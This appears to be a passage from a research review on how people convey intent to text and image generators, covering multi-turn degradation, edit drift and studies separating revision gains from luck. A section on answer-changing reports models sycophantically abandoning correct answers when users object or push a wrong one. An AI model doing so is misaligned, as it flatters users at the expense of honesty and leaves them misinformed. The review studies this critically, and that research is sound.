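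Developers might treat prompts and accepted images as a free record of what people like and train new models on it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that this could make a model favour its own preferred wording even more, because some phrases in the record are there only because an earlier model responded to them.

### Saying less to a chatbot and more to an agent

How much people spell out in a request also depends on what they expect the recipient to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among requests to carry out a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A request that might have read "translate this to English" in 2023 might be just "to English" in 2025, or the pasted text with no instruction.

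Some of these prompts came in the middle of a conversation, where "do the same for the rest" is clear. But the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić think people now trust the model to infer more and leave some of the specifying to it.

That may be right, but the measure covers only whether a prompt names an action, not how much detail it gives about the desired result. It counts "make me a poster," which says little else, but not a ten-page report pasted in without a request, which gives the model far more information. The figures also don't show that any one person changed their habits, because ChatGPT gained many new users between the two years and people choose which conversations to share.

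Technical users may be moving in the opposite direction. Šekrst and Karlić got the opposite results from a preliminary sample of prompts associated with a Reddit community about prompting. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, found something similar among 16 professionals with long experience of AI tools. Each chose a project that would take a few months, such as a literature review or a new musical instrument, and spent 20 minutes describing it for a human colleague and another 20 describing it for an AI.

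Participants' descriptions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague. They gave the colleague what Petridis et al. call a compass, meaning a goal, some reasons to care about it and room to choose a route. They gave the AI railway tracks: all 16 participants prescribed what it should produce, down to templates and lists of deliverables, and half listed the sources it should use. One asked it to score the novelty of a piece of research from 0 to 100.

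The participants expected the AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its purpose, whereas they expected a colleague to fill in the missing details correctly. One worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful system that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. They also felt they had to give the AI permission to explore, which none of them spelled out for a person.

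Nobody ran these specifications, so the study documents what experienced users believed about models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It can't show whether the extra 171 words would have led to better work, or whether the AI would have done as well with the compass. All the participants also worked at Google DeepMind, the researchers' institution.

Long tasks do give people a good reason to say more at the start. The volunteer can see a poster within a minute and correct it, but someone who delegates a project may wait hours for the first result, by which time a misunderstanding may have spoiled a lot of work. Several participants tried to regain the chance to revise by writing it into the specification. One told the AI to report every day on what it had found and what it planned to do next, and to ask immediately when it was uncertain.

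## What the model does with a correction

A correction can fail in three ways. Suppose the first poster shows a ginger cat and the volunteer writes "make the cat grey". The model may draw another ginger cat. It may make the cat grey, but turn it ginger again two versions later, when the volunteer asks for bigger lettering. Or it may make the cat grey, but also draw books over the blank strip for sponsors' names.

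The volunteer may be able to fix an ignored correction by rewording it and a lost one by repeating it, but if a revision damages the poster, the best response is often to go back to the previous version.

### How a conversation reaches the model

A conversational system sends the earlier messages and replies back to the model with each new request, labelled by author, so a correction deletes nothing. The old draft stays in the input beside the instruction to change it, and the model has to infer which parts still apply.

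A model can easily replace something when the correction names it. An assumption that nobody mentions again is harder to remove. Say the volunteer asks a chatbot for a short text announcing the sale, and the chatbot guesses that the proceeds will go to the local library and includes that in the draft. The volunteer overlooks the guess and asks for something shorter. The guess is now part of the conversation, the volunteer has apparently accepted it, and nothing distinguishes it from a fact the volunteer supplied. A model that tends to stay consistent with earlier turns will probably keep it.

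### Giving an instruction in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured how much this matters. The researchers split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long he needs before the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting. A language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing whichever fitted the conversation.

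The researchers tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables and summarising several documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. They ran every instruction ten times on each model, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

Splitting the instruction lowered scores by 39% on average. Models that received the same pieces as a single list scored about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the new wording wasn't the main cause. The split version even had a scoring advantage, since a model could try an answer after every piece and only its best one counted.

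Running each instruction ten times also made it possible to separate the loss into changes in aptitude and unreliability. The paper defines aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on the same instruction, roughly what it achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82 to 71 points on good runs and from 68 to 24 on bad runs.

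The information often got through. The same pieces of information could lead to a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in the next, depending partly on what the model happened to write early on. Even with random sampling turned off, good and bad runs differed by about 30 points, because small early differences grew.

The researchers trace the failures to several behaviors. Models attempt a full answer before they have enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on that answer. They give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. They also write long replies, which contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test wrote replies a third longer than the others' and did no better. The failures can appear after only a few messages. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's score on its bad runs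 dropped from 81 points to 38 when the instruction came in two pieces instead of one.

This tests adding details, which is only part of what people do when they revise. The simulated user doesn't point out mistakes, as a real person would. But one variant comes close to a real correction. After giving the last detail, the simulated user told the model that its earlier answers were wrong, repeated every detail in one list and asked it to try again. Scores improved but stayed below those of a model that received the same list in a fresh conversation. The model had all the information and had been told that its answers were wrong, so the remaining gap must come from the earlier conversation.

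For users, the paper therefore recommends asking the model to collect all the requirements into one instruction and starting a new conversation with it.

### The same test on newer models

Philippe Laban, the study's first author, and his team have since rerun it on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss was 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement from the original 39% may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new loss relative to the single list of pieces, while the 39% was relative to the original instruction. Relative to the list, the older models lost about 36%.

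*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports another repeat of the test. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. These losses are in points rather than percentages of the starting score, so they can't be compared directly with the 33%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost 19.3 points in the same test, so Luna's loss is about 30% smaller. Grok scored highest with complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a model that is better at the task isn't necessarily better at handling instructions that arrive in pieces.

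The loss also appears in factual question answering, where *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found an average decline of 17% across ten models. Letting the models search for documents raised their scores but didn't remove the decline.

This doesn't seem to be an inherent limit of language models, though. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models that initially lost at least 31% recovered 75% to 100% of that loss after training on this kind of conversation. One model's score on calling software tools rose from 37.8 to 76.2.

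### Removing the model's own replies

If earlier answers mislead the model, removing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying finished conversations with the user's messages intact and every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again.

On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (51%) became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes (15%) became failures. Some of these changes would probably have happened in any rerun, because the models didn't always give the same output even with random sampling turned off. The net gain is a more reliable measure, and it was modest, at 108 more right answers in 1,924 conversations, or about six percentage points. Across all tasks and models, the average gain was 2.7 points. The shorter conversation doesn't explain the gain, since filler of the same length as the original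 replies worked equally well on a smaller sample.

The average combines very different results. Scores rose by 22 points for calls to software tools and fell by 13 for code. A plausible reason is that a tool call is short and easy to rebuild from the user's messages, while a program contains earlier work that later messages refer to. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a partial recovery in maths and gives examples of models confused by their own earlier answers.

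Deleting all the earlier output removes the wrong assumptions in it, but also leaves "make it greener" with nothing to refer to. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead added a step before the model that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which reduced the loss considerably. This step combines the messages as users could do by hand, but it is hidden from them and can also get the request wrong.

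### "Improve it"

The pieces in these experiments all contained specific information. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested feedback that contains almost none. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, data-science code and difficult maths, and ran every task for 12 turns. In some runs, they repeated a vague request, such as to improve or refine the result. In others, they repeated a specific one, such as to make an idea more practical, make code faster or explain each step of a proof in more detail.

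Code fared worst. At first, up to 90% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed their tests, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth turn. Under vague requests, its programs also grew to more than 40 times their original length. Even a specific request could do harm. When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude for faster code, an AI judge's rating of how well the program suited the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10.

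Direction worked better for ideas. Requests for practicality brought Claude's ideas to nearly perfect scores for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn. Requests for novelty made ideas more original at first and then less feasible. These requests also changed the ideas' meaning considerably. On a scale where 0 means the same meaning, Claude's last idea was 0.73 from its first. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the distance was only 0.38, and the model mostly repeated itself at increasing length.

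Later turns improved accuracy in maths. Claude's average rose from 32% to 45%, and asking for more detail took it to 76% by the last turn. The same request took Llama to 82%, from a starting average of about 7%. Llama's final score is surprisingly high for such a small model on olympiad-level problems, and the AI that marked the answers may have been too generous.

From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and the request to improve it, without the original task. It had no way to recover details missing from that output, so a program could easily lose a requirement that its tests still checked. An ordinary chatbot keeps the original request in its context and would probably drift less.

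The experiment isolates what vague feedback can contribute. Like "8K" in an image prompt, "improve it" gives the model almost no information about the particular user, so any changes that follow must come from the model's training and the current draft.

### Changing an answer because someone objected

"Are you sure?" contains even less information, yet models often change their answers in response. On matters of taste, such as whether the cat should be grey, a model should follow the volunteer, who is the authority. But a poster also contains facts. If the volunteer asks whether the 14th is really a Saturday, and it is, the model should keep the date.

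Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separate two reasons for changing an answer. In one condition, the user pressures the model by suggesting a wrong answer and asking whether it is sure. In the other, the user supplies a reference note that supports the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and fixed 60.7% of its wrong ones when given the note. Qwen3-8B abandoned 17.1% and fixed 53.7%. All four small models tested used the note less when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

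Training a model to resist pressure to change its answers can also make it less responsive to good evidence. On one set of factual claims, such training made Llama give in 33 percentage points less often, but it also made Llama accept good evidence about 50 points less often. Training for both resistance to pressure and acceptance of good evidence reduced this conflict but did not remove it.

Models differ widely in how often they give up a correct answer when challenged. In *Who Flips?* (2026), which used counterarguments, the share of correct answers given up ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across the tested models.

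A newer model is not always steadier, either. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 leading commercial models for a verdict on each of 240 short moral scenarios, then added one line from the user and asked again. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, they compared each conversation with a control that omitted the added line. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changing its verdict by 25.5 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the older Sonnet 4.6. A mild challenge that offered no alternative raised the rate by 4.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6. The effects were much larger on scenarios where a model's answers already varied.

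However, a challenge can be useful. On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in 15% of replies when nobody objected and in 70% to 91% under most of the challenges. Of the replies that showed working, 85% to 94% had correct final answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without recalculating, and an opposing opinion made it drop right answers more readily than wrong ones.

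The same objection can therefore lead one model to check its answer properly and another to accept the objection without checking. Even a proper check only recovers what the model could have worked out by itself, such as the day of the week. It can't reveal the colour of the cat, which only the volunteer knows.

### What an edit does to the rest of the picture

The volunteer might hope to avoid these problems with an image editor, since the current poster already contains everything decided so far. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of editing over several turns. A step-wise editor uses only the latest picture and instruction, while a context-aware editor also uses the earlier ones.

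After a step-wise editor follows the instruction "keep the bottom strip blank", its later inputs include the picture with the blank strip but not the instruction. When the volunteer later asks for more books, the input doesn't indicate that the strip is reserved.

A more basic problem is also that many editors regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that should stay the same, and the copy is never quite exact. The next edit starts from that copy. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors build up because editors usually learn from clean images, but from the second edit on they work on their own slightly altered output. The researchers ran 15 steps on the open editor FLUX.2 Klein, with five real edits, each followed by two instructions to "keep the image as is". An animal's fur still lost its fine texture, and the colours shifted strongly.

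The changes are partly systematic. *Agent Banana* (2026) found that regions nobody had asked to edit gradually took on the generator's typical textures and style, even when each picture looked realistic on its own. A drawing style that took the volunteer several attempts to get could therefore slowly give way to the model's default.

Chen and colleagues tested several image editors on 100 sequences of eight edits. A vision-language model gave each result two scores from 0 to 10, one for following the latest instruction and one for consistency with the starting picture, allowing for all the changes requested so far.

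| Editor | Instruction, first edit | Instruction, fourth edit | Consistency, first edit | Consistency, fourth edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 9.75 | 9.53 | 9.79 | 9.06 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.65 | 9.31 | 9.58 | 8.53 |
| GPT Image 2 | 9.02 | 8.62 | 8.72 | 7.82 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 9.73 | 9.34 | 9.60 | 7.69 |
| BAGEL (open model) | 8.69 | 4.57 | 9.14 | 5.55 |

All four commercial editors follow the fourth instruction nearly as well as the first, but their consistency falls more than their instruction following. Seedream is the clearest case, losing 0.4 points on instructions and 1.9 on consistency. If either score drops below 6, both count as zero for the rest of the sequence, so the averages mix small deviations with complete failures. This rule affects both scores equally, though, so it can't explain why consistency falls further.

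*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) gives an example of such a decline over a longer sequence. An editor trained without a component for preserving identity followed every request over ten edits, but the chef in the picture gradually became a different person.

Dorfman and colleagues substantially reduced the drift with about four and a half hours of training on one processor. During training, their editor worked through ten edits on its own outputs, while a second model, which always had the original image and the full list of instructions, supplied the training signal. This resembles the advice to chatbot users to return to the original material and apply all the requests together.

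### Which failures have shrunk

Image editing models now rarely ignore corrections, at least when given one clear instruction at a time. Text conversations have improved less. The fall from 39% to 33% includes every kind of wrong final answer, so it doesn't show whether a model never used a detail or used it and then dropped it.

Lost corrections are easier to identify in longer documents. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) gave research agents, which search for sources and write reports, several rounds of feedback. One agent satisfied 90% of all earlier requests at the second turn but only 66% by the fourth, although the earlier feedback was still in its input. All the agents also broke about 20% to 30% of the previously correct content.

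There is little evidence of progress on this failure. Scale Labs reports that Gemini's score on MultiChallenge, a test of realistic long conversations, nearly doubled over successive generations, to 65.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the test also measures skills other than keeping earlier corrections, and GPT-5.1 Thinking scored only 0.2 points higher than GPT-5 Thinking.

Damage to other parts has shrunk the most in text documents, where it started very high. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make a change and then undo it, for instance to split an accounting ledger into files by category and then merge them again. A perfect editor would return the original document. Each step was a separate session, so earlier conversation could not confuse the models. The figures below give the share of the document that survived.

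| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |

The scores also fall when a model carries out an instruction wrongly, so not all of the loss is damage to parts the user wanted to keep. The decline is still steep. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 look equally good after two edits but differ by 12 points after 20, so a user can't judge from a short trial how well a model will hold up over many revisions. Python files were the only one of 52 document types that most of the models handled reliably. Four of the models did slightly worse on average when given tools for editing files directly.

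## How much of the improvement comes from trying again

Someone who generates five posters from the same prompt and keeps the best one will probably end up with a better poster than the first. So a study that compares users' first results with their best ones measures how many times they tried as well as how much they conveyed to the model.

If scores follow a bell curve and nothing improves between attempts, the best one still looks better and better:

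| Number of attempts | Average score of the best one, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If revision has no effect, the best of five attempts still beats the first 80% of the time by luck, while the fifth beats the first only 50% of the time. Comparing the first attempt with the last therefore avoids mistaking luck for improvement, provided that the user didn't stop because the last result happened to be good.

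*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) includes a test of selection without revision. An old image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, made several pictures for each prompt, and a second model picked one. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects, colours and positions, picking from eight pictures instead of four raised the score from 69.3 to 72.4. When a different model did the picking, four pictures were enough to score 72.4, and eight scored 78.2. A user who chooses well can therefore improve their results considerably without telling the model anything.

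### Two gaps

Vafa and colleagues distinguish the producibility gap, which is what a user loses because the model can't produce the ideal output, from the steerability gap, which is what the user loses because they can't steer the model to the best output it can produce.

Suppose the volunteer would give the ideal poster 10 points and the best poster the model can produce 9, but ends up with one worth 6. The producibility gap is 1 point (10 − 9) and the steerability gap is 3 (9 − 6). Nobody can calculate either gap in ordinary use, because that would require knowing the volunteer's preferences and searching everything the model could draw.

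Using one of the model's own outputs as the target avoids both difficulties. The producibility gap is then zero, and the steerability gap is the distance between the target and the user's result, as judged by other people.

"Can produce" is a weak condition, though. The model generated the target once, from one prompt and one random seed, so even a user who guessed the exact prompt would usually get a somewhat different result. Part of the measured gap is therefore due to chance, and rewording the prompt can't remove it.

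A highly steerable model also isn't necessarily good. A model that could draw only one poster would be perfectly steerable towards that poster but useless for anything else.

### Five attempts with ten image models

For their main study, Vafa and colleagues made each target image by giving an image model a random caption from PixelProse, a collection of detailed image descriptions. Participants saw the image but not the caption, and had five attempts to reproduce it with the same model. The study covered ten models from 2022 to 2024, 554 target images and 277 participants.

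Separate judges would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the reproductions, very dissatisfied with 27%, and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in 62% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash, but each model's figure has a standard error of four or five points, so some of that spread is noise.

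If attempts scatter around their average in a bell curve, a rate of 62% means that the average fifth attempt was about 0.43 standard deviations better than the average first one. People did improve, but by much less than the 1.16 standard deviations expected from simply picking the best of five attempts.

The study's similarity scores support the same conclusion. They come from DreamSim, a neural network designed to judge similarity roughly as people do. For the eight models other than DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, the average score rose about 9%, from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth. Selection can't explain this rise, because everyone made five attempts and all of them counted. From the first attempt to the best one, the average improvement across the study was 23%, so more than half of the apparent gain depends on looking at the best attempt instead of the last.

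The models also caused some of the failures. Judges compared each prompt with the target and with the image it had produced. The first prompt described the target better than its own output in 54% of cases, and the last prompt did so in 62%, although a difference of this size could be chance. Many participants had described the target well enough for another person, but the image model didn't produce what they described.

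### The blind rewriter

For the blind-edit control, Vafa and colleagues took 100 of these sessions at random and asked GPT-4o for four different, "more detailed" variations of each participant's first prompt. They generated one image from each variation and kept the one with the highest DreamSim score. If none scored higher than the participant's first image, they counted the improvement as zero. In effect, the participant's prompts and GPT-4o's each gave five images to choose from, including the same first image.

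This comparison produced the 52% figure given earlier. With 20 variations instead of four, the rewriter achieved 87% of people's average improvement.

The 87% is evidence that people conveyed something, because they did better with four revisions than the rewriter did with 20. The 52% alone therefore doesn't show that revision is half luck. The rewriter's progress, however, looks very much like luck. Going from five pictures to 21 raises the expected best score from 1.16 to 1.89 standard deviations, a factor of 1.62, and the rewriter's improvement grew by a factor of 1.67. By the same arithmetic, the rewriter would have needed about 40 to 50 pictures to match what people got from five, so being able to see the target and the earlier images helped about as much as making eight to ten times as many attempts.

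Some of the 52% may also come from a general improvement in wording rather than luck. The rewriter was instructed to add more detail, and the targets came from detailed captions, so longer prompts may have helped regardless of what they added.

But a rewriter that invents details will get many of them wrong, which can make the results worse. Automatic rewriting did so in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, and David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that it "just doesn't work well" when the goal is to match a picture closely. Participants in that experiment had to accept whatever the rewriter sent to the image model, whereas the blind rewriter in Vafa and colleagues' control needed only one good guess in four, because the bad ones didn't count.

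A simpler control would be to run the participant's first prompt five times without changing it. This would show how much of the improvement comes from the image model's randomness, and comparing these results with those from the blind rewrites would show how much generic rewording adds.

### Choosing the seed

Each attempt in the main study used a new random seed, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the picture came from the new wording. So Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the eight models that accept a seed, and let participants choose it. Someone who liked the style of a picture could keep its seed and change only the prompt.

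Letting people choose the seed made no significant difference. The average score over five attempts was 0.674 with a choice of seed and 0.672 without. People who could choose started slightly higher, at 0.663, and finished at 0.690. One likely reason is that keeping a seed fixed helps only if it's a good one, and participants had no way to find the seed that produced the target among more than four billion.

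In another experiment, the researchers restricted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to one, two or three seeds, for both the targets and the participants' images. The fewer seeds the model had, the closer people came to the target. However, the restricted versions were worse at approximating pictures made by other models, so the restriction reduced producibility. The effect of seeds matters for the two studies below because both gave participants a favourable seed.

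### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the study with five language models, all from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini. They had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone, and these rewrites became the study's 118 targets. The 62 participants saw the original headline and the target, and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn the original into the target.

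Judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. The last headline was closer to the target than the first in 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of three points, so there is no sign of improvement. Claude had the highest rate, 59%, and GPT-4o the lowest, 40%.

One participant's session shows how this can happen. The target was an academic-sounding headline that ended in "A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The first instruction asked for something like a scientific article, and the result included "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". The participant then kept the old instructions and added new ones, including a request to make the headline less scientific. The fifth result, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", was further from the target than the first.

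The rules made this task artificially hard. Participants could not use words from the target unless the original headline also contained them, because otherwise they could have told the model to repeat the target. A real user who wanted the word "evolution" in a headline would just ask for it. The result is good evidence that people struggle to convey a style indirectly, but it doesn't show much about how well they convey things they are free to name.

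### A game with a score

A larger, older dataset seems to show much more progress. *ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) describes an online game in which players tried to reproduce a target image with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The dataset contains 51,026 attempts at 191 targets by about 2,250 players, recorded between March and May 2023. Some targets were photographs from Wikipedia and others were AI-generated.

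After every attempt, the player saw a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to the target. The researchers computed the score with CLIP and scaled it so that entering the hidden prompt that produced the target would give exactly 100. The score correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.58).

Vodrahalli and Zou fixed the seed for each target, so the same prompt always gave the same picture. They chose the seed by trying 50 with the hidden prompt and keeping the one whose picture came closest to the target. They fixed it partly to stop players from drawing new seeds until they got lucky, though they note that players could still do something similar by making small changes to the wording.

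The average score rose from 51.9 for players' first prompts to 70.3 for what appear to be their best prompts, although the paper describes the later ones as their last. The analysis defines the endpoint as the best prompt a player found, and a caption labels it the "last (best) prompt". An appendix gives slightly different averages, 56.7 and 73.0, again without clearly distinguishing final from best. The 18-point gain therefore probably includes the benefit of picking the best of about nine attempts.

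Even if the figures did refer to the last attempt, they would have a similar problem, because players could stop whenever they liked and many presumably stopped once they had a good score. In Vafa and colleagues' study, everyone made five attempts, so the fifth was as likely as any other to be unlucky.

On average, 48.6% of individual edits raised the score, about 41% lowered it, and 10.2% changed it by less than a point. Vodrahalli and Zou suggest treating the score as a random process with a slight upward bias.

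The players could still have learned a lot. Suppose luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 12 points. If only luck affects the scores, half of the edits will raise the score, and the best of nine attempts will still be about 18 points better than the first. If each edit also adds two points to the average, the average will rise by 16 points over nine attempts, but only about 55% of the edits will raise the score. The success rate of single edits barely distinguishes these cases. The average score on each successive attempt, among players who made the same number of attempts, would distinguish them much better.

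Two other results from the game are better evidence of transmission. When a target showed a famous person or landmark, players who named it in at least one prompt needed fewer attempts to reach a high score than players who didn't. A name gives the model information about that particular target, unlike a phrase such as "highly detailed".

GPT-4 also played, with up to 20 attempts per target. In one version, it received each generated image and its score before writing the next prompt, and its average score kept rising for about 15 rounds. In the other version, it saw the target but none of its earlier results. Because the comparison uses average scores rather than the best ones, the improvement must have come from the feedback. An early version of Gemini that had no training for multi-turn conversation didn't improve with feedback.

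### Ten rounds with the target's own seed

Trinh, Seidenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Prompts?*, report that revising prompts brings generated images substantially closer to a target image. They asked 20 people at a university to reproduce ten images each with Stable Diffusion 3, using exactly ten rounds of prompting per image. The participants' images used the same seed as the targets, so the right prompt would have reproduced the target exactly.

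The researchers used four automatic measures of similarity, each with a different group of five people. They later dropped one measure and its group because the measure agreed poorly with the participants' own rankings. This left 15 people and 150 targets.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average first attempt scored 0.053 below the average tenth. The sixth attempt was still 0.023 below the tenth, so more than 40% of the total gain came after it. The researchers describe a plateau after the sixth round because scores from the seventh onwards weren't significantly different from the tenth, but the small differences between the late rounds are hard to detect with 15 people.

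Participants also ranked their own ten images. In 65 of the 150 cases, they ranked an image from one of the last two rounds as closest, compared with an expected 30 if every round were equally likely. The tenth round accounts for 44 of these cases and the ninth for 21, although their average similarity scores were almost identical. Something other than similarity may therefore have favoured the final image. For example, some people may have returned to their best prompt for the last round, or felt that the final version ought to be the best. Trinh and colleagues mention that the fixed number of rounds could have introduced bias.

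The other 85 favourites came from the first eight rounds. Keeping only the latest image would have meant losing the favourite in most sessions, so selection was still useful even though the average was improving.

### Why the gains look so different

The three studies measured different things:

| | Attempts per target | Seed | Visible score | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and Zou | About nine, player's choice | Fixed, chosen to suit the target | Always | First with best, apparently | 51.9 to 70.3 out of 100 |
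| Vafa and colleagues | Five | New for each attempt | Never | First with last | Last is closer in 62% of cases |
| Trinh and colleagues | Ten | Same as the target's | For half the targets | Average in each round | Up 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The last two results are very close, although one paper concludes that revision doesn't reliably help and the other that it helps substantially. In Trinh and colleagues' statistical model, the random variation between attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.063. By the fifth round, the average score had risen by 0.028, or 0.44 standard deviations. With a shift of that size, the fifth attempt beats the first about 62% of the time, the same rate that Vafa and colleagues found. The tenth attempt would beat the first about 72% of the time.

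This conversion is rough because the studies used different models, measures and seeds, but it suggests that the disagreement is mostly about what to call the result. An improvement can be real on average and still be absent from more than a third of sessions, so a user making only one poster would call it "not reliable".

The score display probably doesn't explain why the game's gain was so large. In Trinh and colleagues' study, people improved at about the same rate whether or not they could see a score, but there were too few participants to rule out a modest benefit.

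Part of the gap comes from the scale, because the game's score stretches CLIP distances so that unrelated pictures score near 0 and very good matches near 100. On the scale Jahani and colleagues used, a rise from 51.9 to 70.3 would be roughly 0.1, which is still at least five times the 0.010 to 0.019 their participants gained over ten attempts. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from comparing players' first scores with their best and letting them decide when to stop. Jahani and colleagues instead averaged ten new images for every prompt and counted every participant's tenth attempt.

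The gains in average scores may not be entirely due to people conveying what they wanted. Neither the game nor the ten-round study compared people's prompts with rewrites made without knowledge of the target, so some of the improvement could come from wording that would have helped with any target.

### Revision against retrying on newer models

The experiments with human users all used models from 2024 or earlier. More recent studies have compared revision with an equal amount of retrying, but they replaced the user with another model.

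*Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) tested three image models from 2025 on prompts that combined up to seven requirements, such as objects, colours, sizes and positions. In the retrying condition, the image model drew 12 or 16 independent pictures and a vision-language model picked the best. In the revision condition, which used the same number of pictures, the vision-language model compared each picture with the prompt and wrote a correction. An image editor then applied the correction, or the image model started again. A third condition split the pictures between two parallel series of revisions.

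The table gives the share of prompts with seven requirements for which the final picture got everything right.

| Image model | Retrying only | Revision only | Two series of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 49.6% | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Nano Banana | 55.4% | 63.6% | 63.7% |
| GPT Image 1 | 51.3% | 58.9% | 61.9% |

Revision did better than retrying alone with all three models. When there was only one requirement, retrying alone succeeded at least 92% of the time and revision added little. One would expect this pattern from the example of the poster with ten details. For Qwen-Image and GPT Image 1, combining revision with some selection gave the best results.

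*IntroSVG* (2026) reports a similar comparison for vector graphics, which are drawings stored as code. The model either critiqued and revised its own drawing three times or drew four independent versions and kept the best, using about the same amount of computation. The paper measured the results with FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is better when lower. First drafts scored 29.76, the best of four 28.43, and third revisions 26.18. Selection therefore produced 37% as much improvement as revision.

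These results show that current systems can use specific corrections, and that such corrections work better than retrying when a request has many parts. They don't show how well people convey what they want, because in Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment both the critic and the image model had the complete written request from the start. The critic's corrections identified instructions the model had failed to follow but added nothing new about the intent. A person who asked for a blank strip at the bottom can likewise point out that it isn't blank, but someone who never mentioned the strip first has to notice that they care about it.

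So the 52% figure shouldn't be applied to current systems. Editing models now follow clear instructions much better, which should make informed revisions more effective. Models that interpret prompts well might also benefit more from a blind rewrite, or their outputs might vary less, leaving less chance of improving by luck. Finding the net effect would take a new experiment with people, a blind rewriter and a current model.

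### What a target on the screen leaves out

A participant who can see the target can compare it with the latest attempt to find what to correct next. The volunteer has only a mental picture, which may include a vivid cat but no background. Target-matching experiments therefore make it much easier than usual to notice what's missing.

They also make success harder in one respect, because every difference from the target counts against the participant, including the number of books in the stack and the angle of the cat's tail. The volunteer would accept thousands of different posters, as long as a few important things were right. A similarity score doesn't weight differences by how much they matter to the volunteer, so a poster could match the target almost perfectly and still have books where the sponsors' names should go.

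Because so many posters would be acceptable, each random draw is also more likely to produce one. Retrying might therefore work well for the volunteer, even if it hardly helps someone reproduce a particular image. Jahani and colleagues make a related distinction between tasks with a clearly defined goal and creative tasks, in which improvement depends more on exploring and choosing than on precision.

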